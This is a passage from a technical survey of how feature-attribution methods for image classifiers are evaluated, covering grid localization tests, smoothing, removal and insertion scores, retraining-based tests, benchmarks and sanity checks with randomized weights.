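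The saliency methods' nearly perfect scores also follow from the construction. An input with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero, so these methods cannot attribute any of the output to it. Even the plain gradient passes, although it scored near chance on the ordinary grid. A method that assigned random positive numbers within the right cell would pass too. A high score on the disconnected grid is therefore only weak evidence for a method, though a low score is strong evidence against it, which is why Rao and colleagues call the test a coarse sanity check.

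Occlusion also does well because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. Its score drops a little in later layers, where the square is larger relative to the grid cells. In the input, the square is 16 pixels wide and each cell is 224. In the last layer of a VGG network, the square is five positions wide and each cell is 14. When a square lies across a border, the disconnected positions under it share the credit for the change in output.

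RISE did poorly on both kinds of grid because pixels that share a mask with important pixels receive some of their credit. Using 6,000 masks instead of 1,000 gave similar results in the cases tested. RISE also gives a positive background value even to pixels without influence, which may explain part of its low score. If a RISE map has an average value of 0.6 in the right cell and 0.5 in each of the other three, its localization score is 0.6/2.1, or 0.29, even though the right cell has the highest average. Subtracting the background would raise the score without changing the ranking of the cells.

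### Why LRP does well at the pixels

LRP was the only saliency method with good scores at the pixels, but this depended on its rules. Rao and colleagues first used the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule in all convolutional layers except the first. They then replaced the z⁺-rule with the γ-rule and varied γ. Localization was good at every layer when γ was 0.1 or more, but poor when it was 0.01 or less, especially at the pixels. The poor results are expected, since a γ near zero makes the rule almost the same as gradient × input.

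Rao and colleagues think that the rules favouring positive contributions do well because they preserve signs. A cell's relevance keeps its sign from the last layer all the way down, and cells with negative relevance drop out of the score. The good score at the pixels would then mostly be the last layer's score carried down. This fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the z⁺-rule's fine detail hardly depends on the later layers. An LRP map can therefore identify the right cell without accurately describing the convolutional layers that the relevance passes through.

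LRP's success on the disconnected grid depends on how the network computes its output. Rao and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a layer that leaves the output unchanged. One new unit adds up the activations from all the disconnected cells, another computes the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer. If the connected cell contributes 2 and the new units contribute 98 and −98, the output is still 2, but the z⁺-rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions only, so 98 per cent of it goes to cells with no influence. Training is unlikely to produce such a layer, but the example shows that LRP's high score doesn't guarantee it will ignore disconnected cells in every network.

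### Smoothing recovers information from noisy maps

A near-chance score does not mean that a gradient map contains no information about the right cell. Suppose every pixel's attribution is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the right cell the noise has a mean of 0.1, and elsewhere it has a mean of zero. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, averaging over neighbouring pixels changes the localization score as follows:

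| Pixels averaged | Localization score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |

If the mean were zero in all four cells, averaging more pixels would leave the expected score at 0.25, so on average smoothing can only reveal a difference that already exists between cells.

Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input with a Gaussian kernel K pixels wide and a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG11, blurred integrated gradients with K = 257 localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though integrated gradients explained the whole network. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies and the best of several noise levels, improved localization less than blurring, except for gradient × input on ResNet-18.

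The experimenters also tested whether the smoothed maps and Grad-CAM succeeded on the same grids. The table gives the rank correlation between the localization scores of each pixel map and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. The figures for VGG19 and ResNet-152 come from the extended paper.

| Pixel map | Network | No smoothing | K = 33 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
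| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

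For integrated gradients on VGG11, the correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.80. This is a correlation between localization scores, one per map, so it shows that the two methods tend to do well and badly on the same inputs. The maps themselves could still differ, since a map that marked only a dog's ear and one that marked only its tail would both score 1. Rao and colleagues do show examples where the smoothed maps look like Grad-CAM's, which is some evidence of a closer match.

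Smoothing also removes much of the detail that makes a pixel map attractive. With K = 129, the standard deviation is about 32 pixels, the width of one cell of a 7 × 7 feature map on a 224-pixel photograph. The grid test hardly penalizes this loss, because it only measures which quarter of the image the attribution falls in. If the attribution fills the correct quarter evenly, smoothing moves roughly a tenth of it into the other quarters, which slightly lowered the scores on the disconnected grid.

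### Batch normalization

Smoothing gradient × input helped on the VGG networks but hardly at all on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was the cause, since ResNets use it and the standard VGG networks do not. A batch normalization layer subtracts a feature map's typical value and rescales the result. They argue that the subtraction makes the signs of the next layer's inputs nearly random. The information about whether something counts for or against a class would then end up in the bias terms, which gradient × input leaves out.

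To test this, they smoothed gradient × input maps on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization. Larger kernels gave no systematic improvement, just as on ResNet-18, and the extended paper reports the same for VGG19. This is good evidence that batch normalization matters, because the two versions of VGG otherwise share a design. It does not directly confirm the explanation about random signs.

The explanation also doesn't cover why smoothing still helps integrated gradients on ResNets, which may be due to completeness. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 5) outputs 0.5 when x = 5.5. Gradient × input gives x a score of 5.5, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives it 0.5, because the path accounts for the bias. Smoothing combines the scores of neighbouring pixels, and their total is only meaningful if it is close to what that part of the image contributed to the output.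 Rao and colleagues, in explaining why smoothing works, point out that this holds for gradient × input when biases have little effect.

The finding means that a technique that improves attribution maps for one network may not do so for another with the same task and similar accuracy. It is also a reason to prefer integrated gradients to gradient × input, despite the extra compute, when a network has batch normalization and the user wants a smoothed pixel map.

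### What the grids cannot judge

Neither kind of grid can test whether attributions are accurate within the right cell. A map that marks the lawn behind a greyhound gets the same score as one that marks the greyhound, and nobody knows which of the two the network relied on. The test is also easier than most real cases because the network is highly confident about every photograph. Maps for uncertain or mistaken predictions may be worse than these scores suggest.

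Average scores can hide occasional failures, so Rao and colleagues sorted each method's maps by localization score and averaged them in groups, from the best 2 per cent to the worst 2 per cent. Every method did badly on some ordinary grids. In many of the worst cases for Grad-CAM and gradient × input at the last layer, the maps marked features in another cell that were consistent with the class, as with the two dogs, and the network may really have used them.

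Even when the methods agree, the user still has to choose a layer. Maps from the last layer localize well but explain only a small part of the network, while pixel maps explain all of it but are often too noisy to read. Rao and colleagues suggest using gradient × input or integrated gradients at the last layer instead of Grad-CAM when a coarse map is enough. In a network with average pooling, these methods produce nearly the same map as Grad-CAM. They do make a difference in the disconnected grids used by Rao and colleagues, because they don't assign credit to cells that have no influence.

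### A network trained with a blind area

The disconnected grids may be artificial, since the experimenters rewired the networks after training. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this by training a network that could not use part of the image from the start. They modified VGG16 and fixed the weights from the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps at zero. Because earlier layers spread information between neighbouring positions, this completely blocked only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of photographs, compared with 90.4 per cent without the block.

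They then tested it on 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class at the bottom. To measure how strongly a map marked the blocked strip, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49 per cent.

| Method | Score for the blocked strip |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9% |
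| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% |
| HiResCAM | 0% |

A second set of 100 images, made with an image generator, gave similar results. This confirms the main finding about CAM methods on a network left unchanged after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM on average gives positive scores to any part of the image with some activity, including parts that don't affect the output.

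HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps were blank across the bottom 61 per cent of the image. Only the bottom 24 per cent could not affect the network's output. The pixels in between can affect it through the earlier convolutional layers, which HiResCAM does not explain. Gradient × input at the last layer has the same limitation.

### Vision transformers

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers for future work. These networks cut an image into patches and process the patches much as a language model processes words. Several later papers used the ordinary grid test on vision transformers, including *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), which uses 3 × 3 grids, and *DAVE* (2026). *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) shrank the grids from 448 to 224 pixels because the transformers required a fixed input size, so each photograph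 was 112 pixels wide.

The comparison by layer also needs changes for vision transformers. In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only one special position, which does not belong to any patch. After the last block of layers, the patches no longer affect the output, so every gradient or removal method would return a blank map there. The partly disconnected grid would also lose its purpose, because attention lets every patch influence every other. Fully disconnected grids should still work, since the photographs go through the network separately.

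Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them transformers. They applied Grad-CAM to a late layer and the gradient methods to the pixels, so their comparison, too, can't separate the effect of the method from that of the layer. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was only 0.35, so a ranking from one network is a weak guide to the ranking on another.

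That test is easy to pass, because a randomly chosen pixel falls inside the box about 60 per cent of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the attribution fell within the object's exact outline, where a random map scores 0.18:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, pixels | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

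On EfficientViT-B2, the plain gradient did better than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM only had to explain the last part of the network. Nishankar and colleagues think the cause is this network's form of attention, which gives every position access to the whole image and makes the last feature maps flatter. The networks also differ in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention. Still, it shows that a late layer does not always localize well, although it did in all seven convolutional networks that Rao and colleagues tested.

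*Playing the network backward* (2026) equalized the resolution of the maps instead of the layer. It averaged every map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and then checked whether the highest block fell on the object. This narrowed the differences between the leading methods. Two versions of LRP did best on ViT-B/16, and Grad-CAM, Layer-CAM and LRP with the γ-rule did best on ResNet-50. The result resembles the effect of smoothing and suggests that coarse maps owe part of their advantage to their resolution. The comparison is still not fully equal, because an LRP map covers the whole network and a Grad-CAM map covers only its last part.

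## Scoring explanations by removing features

The grid tests can show that a map marks the wrong photograph, but not which parts of the right one mattered. Removal scores are meant to test this for any trained network. An experimenter removes features in the order an attribution ranks them and records the output. If the ranking is accurate, removing the top features should change the output a lot, and removing the bottom ones should hardly change it. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which features matter, but has to replace the removed ones with something, so these scores have the same weakness as perturbation methods.

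### Six scores on one small network

The deletion score removes the most relevant features first and averages the output over all the steps:

deletion = 1/(n + 1) × sum over k from 0 to n of f(x without its top k features).

For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), suppose removed inputs are set to 0. If an attribution ranks the inputs x1, x2, x3, removing them in that order gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, counting the output before any removal, for an average of 0.5. The ranking x3, x1, x2 gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the first ranking, which puts the unused input x3 last, correctly gets the better score.

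Least-relevant-first removal reverses the order, so a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the top-ranked features first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that insertion equals least-relevant-first removal if both run to the end, because they pass through the same partial images in opposite directions. In practice the two often differ. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues, who popularized insertion and deletion, set deleted pixels to zero but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph.

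Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from work on text and judge a set R of selected words or features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when R disappears, and sufficiency is the drop when only R remains. For the two rankings, with the top two inputs as R, the scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Better | x1, x2, x3 | x3, x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Average output, most relevant removed first | Low | 0.5 | 0.75 |
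| Least relevant first | Average output, least relevant removed first | High | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Insertion | Average output, most relevant restored first | High | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without R) | High | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(R alone) | Low | 0 | 0 |

Sufficiency can't distinguish the two rankings here. Because x1 alone keeps the output at 1, the set of x3 and x1 is sufficient even though x3 contributes nothing.

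These five scores use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions. It treats them as predictions of how far the output will fall and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average over perturbations I of [ (sum of ai × Ii) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²,

where Ii is the amount subtracted from input i. The result depends on which perturbations the experimenter includes. On the small network, occlusion gives the attribution (0, 0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the test removes one input at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients has 0.17. If it removes every possible set of inputs equally often, occlusion has 0.29 and integrated gradients has 0.14. The better method changes although the network, the attributions and the formula stay the same.

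### Criteria that reverse one another

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. Their example model has four binary features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity is measured by removing one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use each explanation's top two features.

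| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution predicts exactly how the output changes when any one feature is removed, but its top two features are the worst pair to keep. They produce an output of only 1 on their own, whereas features 2 and 3 produce 7. Features 3 and 4 are the best pair to remove, because that leaves only the first attribution's top two. The criteria conflict even though the model is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output. They conflict because one measures the effect of removing single features, another measures the output of a pair on its own, and the third measures the output of the remaining features after a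 pair is removed.

The proof shows only that reversals are possible. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, provide evidence from image classifiers that they are common. They ranked eight methods in nine combinations of model and dataset, once by removing the most relevant features first and once by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings never exceeded 0.8. In the three-family study by Stassin and colleagues, which used six faithfulness scores, no pair of scores was significantly correlated on every model and dataset.

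### A perturbation test of perturbation methods

A removal score may favour perturbation methods because it is also a perturbation test. This is clearest for occlusion, where a score that removes one patch at a time, with the same patches and filling as the occlusion map, is predicted perfectly by the map because the map is a list of the same results. A greedy search or an optimized mask can go further and minimize something close to the deletion score, exploiting any artefacts that lower it.

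The overlap between method and score is usually less complete. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE in the same paper as their insertion and deletion scores. Both RISE and insertion record the model's output for partly visible images, but RISE hides smooth blobs, while insertion restores individual pixels. A method from the family that a score favours can therefore still do badly if it removes features at a different scale from the score.

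The other problem is that the network wasn't trained on images like these. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how unusual the altered images are by their distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. It reports that 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data, while 80 per cent of the deletion score comes from images that are still fairly normal. Insertion starts with a completely replaced image, so it rewards methods that quickly make the input resemble the training data again, which isn't necessarily the same as finding the evidence for the class.

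For most of the replacements that Picard and colleagues checked, the classifier confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of the replacement, so such images aren't neutral. Gevaert and colleagues reduce this problem by removing at most 15 per cent of the pixels. This keeps the images closer to the originals, but the score then tests only the highest-ranked pixels.

### The replacement value can pick the winner

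The choice of replacement matters even for a linear model. Picard and colleagues show that if removed features are set to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible deletion score. If removal means adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad achieve it instead.

The function f = 2x1 + 5x2 at the input (4, 1) shows how zeroing a feature differs from adding noise to it. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 8, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5. Adding 0.5, the average of the noise, to each input in turn raises the output by 1 and 2.5. Zeroing therefore scores a feature by its weight times its input, whereas the noise score depends only on the weight. Because this noise raises the output when the weights are positive, the score has to be the size of the change rather than the fall in output. Han and colleagues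 found the same split between methods in a trained network.

Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and scored them on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. To remove features, they tried added noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and replacements that preserve part of an image's frequency spectrum. The deletion ranking changed a great deal depending on the replacement, while the insertion ranking was much steadier. That steadiness isn't good evidence of accuracy, because much of the insertion score comes from unfamiliar images, and the same artefact could influence every version of the test.

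Some removal scores depend less than others on what replaces the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white, random and uniform replacements on ResNet-50. When they deleted pixel by pixel, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the rankings of methods under two replacements sometimes fell below 0.2, meaning that fewer than 60 per cent of the pairs of methods kept their order. When they deleted patches of 14 × 14 pixels, the correlation always exceeded 0.85, or more than 92 per cent of the pairs. Patch deletion looks safer, although a stable ranking can still be wrong and these figures come from one network and one patch size.

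In tests by Picard and colleagues, replacements that removed more information also made the images more unusual. Filling the gaps with an inpainting model did not solve this trade-off. They propose using a synthetic image as the replacement, optimized so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improved the trade-off, but the replacement is different for every model, which complicates comparisons between models.

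Medical images give an extreme example of a replacement that hides real differences. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table shows deletion scores on 116 test scans, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
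|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, every method scored about the same as a random order. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan, so a few such patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were. Attention masking needs no replacement value because it stops the transformer from attending to a patch. With masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients, scored far better than a random order.

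Which of the two leading methods ranks first on average depends on the replacement, as Poolpol and colleagues stress, but the gaps are 0.01 or less and the confidence intervals overlap widely. There is better evidence that both methods outperform HiResCAM, since they do so with all four replacements, though their lead is also small with black patches.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed making altered images familiar to a network by training on them, a method they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes an attribution for every training and test image, removes the top-ranked pixels from each and trains a new network on the altered training images. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the attribution method. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings in this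 test.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures how much information the data still contain, rather than which features the original network used. A retrained network can use parts of the image that the original network ignored.

Suppose again that the three-input network, which uses only x1 and x2, was trained only on (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A correct attribution ranks x1 and x2 first. Removing both from the data and retraining produces a network that reads x3 and makes no mistakes. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR rates the attribution as worthless. Someone auditing the original network would draw the wrong conclusion from this result, but it would be correct for someone who wants to know which inputs carry unique information about the class.

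The retrained network can also learn from the blank pixels. If a good method removes a cat-shaped region from every photograph of a cat, the network can learn to recognise the outline of the hole. Accuracy then stays high because the method located the cat correctly. Rong and colleagues identified this leak of class information as the reason ROAR ranks methods differently depending on whether it removes the most or the least relevant pixels first.

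The cost is a further drawback. Testing eight methods at ten levels of removal means training 80 networks for each network under study.

### Filling gaps and training for gaps

Rong and colleagues responded in 2022 with ROAD ("remove and debias"), which needs no retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The replacement pixels blend into their surroundings, which makes the shape of the mask less detectable to the network. In their experiments on two datasets, the rankings of explanation methods became consistent whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first.

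Duan and colleagues tested how far this consistency extends by applying ROAD, with both orders of removal, to a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs and an Inception-v4 trained on pictures of food. None of the correlations between the four rankings exceeded 0.8. This is a small sample, and disagreement between different models isn't necessarily a fault, because a method can be accurate for one network and inaccurate for another. Disagreement between the two removal orders on the same network is harder to excuse, because ROAD was designed to fix it.

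Duan and colleagues also object that ROAD fills the gaps with real pixel values instead of removing the features, so nobody can be sure the filling is neutral. Like blurring, interpolation can fail to remove large smooth objects.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) present an in-domain deletion test in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They train a classifier on images with missing patches, so that such images are within its training distribution. They then explain and test that same classifier, whereas ROAR explains one network and tests another. The test removes one patch at a time and correlates the drops in the output with the patches' attributions. The study compared 23 attribution methods and found that models designed to be explainable did better than standard ones. Raw attributions, with their signs kept, also did better than earlier work had suggested.

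The test's design limits it in two ways. It is most circular for occlusion with the same patches and filling, which must get a perfect correlation. Removing features one at a time also misses redundancy. On the three-input network, every drop is zero, so the correlation is undefined.

### Pixels win on deletion, regions on insertion

Englebert and colleagues compared all three families of methods on the same 2,000 ImageNet photographs when they published Poly-CAM. They removed or restored 224 pixels at a time, replacing removed pixels with those from a blurred copy of the photograph. Because they were promoting their own method, the results for the other methods matter more here than Poly-CAM's good results.

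| Method | Family | VGG16 insertion (high) | VGG16 deletion (low) | ResNet-50 insertion (high) | ResNet-50 deletion (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Saliency | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Gradient × input | Saliency | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | Saliency | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| RISE | Perturbation | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
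| Grad-CAM | Activation | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Score-CAM | Activation | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Layer-CAM | Activation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poly-CAM | Activation | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

For both networks, integrated gradients and gradient × input are the two best methods on deletion and the two worst on insertion. SmoothGrad, another saliency method, doesn't fit this pattern. The perturbation methods do well on insertion, as expected from the circularity argument, but occlusion has the worst deletion score in the table. Its 64-pixel squares are much coarser than the pixels the test removes.

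Englebert and colleagues say that gradient methods get good deletion scores almost automatically because they mark whatever affects the output most. They take the poor insertion scores as evidence that the marked pixels aren't enough to identify the class.

The scores may depend on the pattern of the removed pixels as well as on whether those pixels mattered. Gradient maps scatter their highest values over the image, so deleting the top pixels leaves specks that spoil the texture of the whole photograph. Restoring scattered pixels to a blurred image doesn't bring back a recognisable object. With a coarse map, the pixels removed or restored form one connected region.

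### Maps that explain nothing

Stassin and colleagues scored nine real methods from all three families alongside three dummy explanations that ignore the network: random numbers, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of the image. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and another ResNet-50 on the small images of CIFAR-10. A trustworthy faithfulness score should rank all three dummies near the bottom.

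None of the six faithfulness scores did so on every model and dataset. With ResNet-50, the random map ranked well on deletion, both for single pixels and for patches. A random map contains no information about what affects the output, so this result supports the idea that scattered damage alone can produce a good score. Another score measures how steadily the output rises as features return in order of importance. It ranked the bright central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

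The central spot is a reasonable baseline because photographers tend to put objects in the middle, and a network may depend on that area. This reasoning doesn't apply to the random map. Stassin and colleagues advise using pairs of similar faithfulness scores to compare methods with similar maps, such as gradient methods with one another, because sparse pixel maps will usually score better than everything else. If that advice is right, these scores are least reliable for comparing different families of methods.

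### Averaging over many tests

One possible remedy for rankings that vary between tests is to combine many tests, as Duan and colleagues did in Meta-Rank, a benchmark of 26 test cases drawn from six convolutional architectures, four datasets and both orders of removal. The individual rankings varied widely. When only the architecture changed, 2 of 18 comparisons had a correlation above 0.8, and when only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 did. LRP ranked last for Inception-v4 on ImageNet but much higher for ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on the same photographs.

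However, rankings at different points in the training of one network were nearly identical. Random noise in the test would have changed those rankings too, so much of the variation probably comes from real differences between networks and datasets.

Meta-Rank combines the cases through pairwise contests. If P is the share of cases in which method A beats method B, the difference between their scores should be close to

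log[ P / (1 − P) ].

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation) | −3.97 |

If the scores use natural logarithms, the gap between the top two methods corresponds to a win rate of only about 56 per cent, so their order means little. The larger gaps are more informative. But the benchmark can only rank saliency methods, not the three families, because it includes no perturbation method and its only link to the activation family is Guided Grad-CAM, a hybrid.

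The top three methods all multiply a slope by the input or by its distance from a baseline. As the linear model showed, a test that replaces pixels with zeros favours such methods. Duan and colleagues hope that a diverse set of cases will cancel out the bias from removing pixels. Adding datasets and networks can average out errors that differ from case to case, but it can't remove a bias that all the cases share.

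Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) varied the scores as well. Their LATEC benchmark, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods on ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. They found that conflicts between metrics can make a ranking unreliable. Expected Gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines taken from the data, ranked highest. Meta-Rank and the comparisons by Englebert and colleagues and Stassin and colleagues did not include this method, so the winner of a benchmark can depend on which methods are tested as well as on the metrics.

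### Orders that survive a change of score

A few comparisons within families hold up. In the tables by Englebert and colleagues, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM stay within 0.02 of one another on insertion and deletion for both networks. This fits Lerma and Lucas's finding that Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same method as Grad-CAM, and it suggests that Score-CAM's hundreds of extra runs improve its scores little. RISE did at least as well as occlusion on all four measurements, although a smaller occluding square might have closed the gap. Integrated gradients beat gradient × input on all four, but the two are almost level in Meta-Rank, with gradient × input slightly ahead.

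The split between deletion and insertion does not carry over to other kinds of data. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) scored five methods on three models that predict whether certain proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. They removed DNA letters by replacing them with "N", the symbol for an unknown letter. On one of the models, integrated gradients had the lowest deletion scores for most of the five proteins and generally the highest insertion scores, so its poor insertion results on photographs are not an inherent weakness.

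Its main rival was in-silico mutagenesis, a perturbation method that changes each letter in turn. For the protein CTCF, in-silico mutagenesis made the prediction fall fastest. For SP1 and TBP, deletion hardly lowered the prediction until late in the process, whichever method was used. These two proteins bind to regions rich in particular letters, so the evidence may be spread over too many positions for a short list of important letters to capture it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods is consistently best.

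Activation methods did better in the breast MRI study partly because they used information about the class. Attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues also made versions of the other methods that average over all three classes. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. When a comparison mixes class-specific maps with general ones, the results may therefore depend more on access to the class than on how each family of methods computes its scores.

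Combining insertion and deletion doesn't rank the families consistently either. Englebert and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients by 0.40 to 0.31 on VGG16, but integrated gradients is slightly ahead on ResNet-50, by 0.36 to 0.35.

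## Tests where the right answer is known

Removal scores are hard to trust because nobody knows the correct ranking of the pixels in a photograph. Researchers can know at least part of the answer in advance if they scramble the network's weights, set the weights by hand, or train the network to depend on a cue they planted. The disconnected grids relied on the same idea, since a photograph with no connection to the output should get no credit.

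### Random weights

An edge detector turns a photograph into a line drawing without using the network, and the drawing can look much like an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on the network's learned weights. They explained the output of a trained network, replaced its weights with random values and explained the output again. If the map stays the same, it can't help a developer find out what the network has learned.

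In the main version of the test, they randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, until no trained weights were left, and compared the maps at every stage. Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results. In a further test, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images, with an accuracy above 95 per cent, but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that hardly differs between such a network and a normal one can't explain how the normal one relates images to labels.

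The results for random weights come from a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and several small networks:

| Method | Family | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Saliency | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Activation | Changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Saliency | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Saliency | Hardly any |
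| Guided Grad-CAM | Activation and saliency | Hardly any |

Guided backpropagation produced much the same picture even when every weight in the network was random. Nie and colleagues' theory predicts this, because random filters are enough to reconstruct the input image.

Gradient × input gives a mixed result because black background pixels raise the rank correlation when the comparison ignores signs, but not when it keeps them. In an image of a handwritten digit, these pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are. Suppose 80 per cent of the pixels are black, and the other pixels have random scores that are unrelated between the two maps. If the comparison ignores signs, the correlation is still 0.98, because the same 80 per cent of pixels rank at the bottom in both maps. If it keeps the signs, half of the nonzero scores rank below the black pixels and half above,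 and the correlation is zero.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same split on photographs. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. A user who looks only at a heatmap's brightness could therefore mistake one from an untrained network for a real explanation.

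### Noise passes the test

A map of fresh random numbers changes completely each time, so it passes this test perfectly. Binder and colleagues showed that the problem also affects real methods with noisy maps. One of the similarity measures in the original test, SSIM, compares two pictures patch by patch. For patches with equal means, it is

SSIM = [ 2 × cov(A, B) + C ] / [ var(A) + var(B) + C ],

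where C is a small constant. Suppose that randomizing the weights leaves a map's signal, with a variance of 1, exactly as it was, but replaces its noise, with a variance of v, by unrelated noise. The SSIM is then about 1/(1 + v). A clean map scores 1 and fails, while a map with a noise variance of 9 scores 0.1 and passes, although the signal is equally insensitive to the weights in both. Gradient maps of deep networks contain a lot of noise of this kind, which may explain part of their good results.

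The choice of measure also mattered in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which ran the test on a vision transformer and found the original and randomized maps more similar by Pearson's correlation than by rank correlation.

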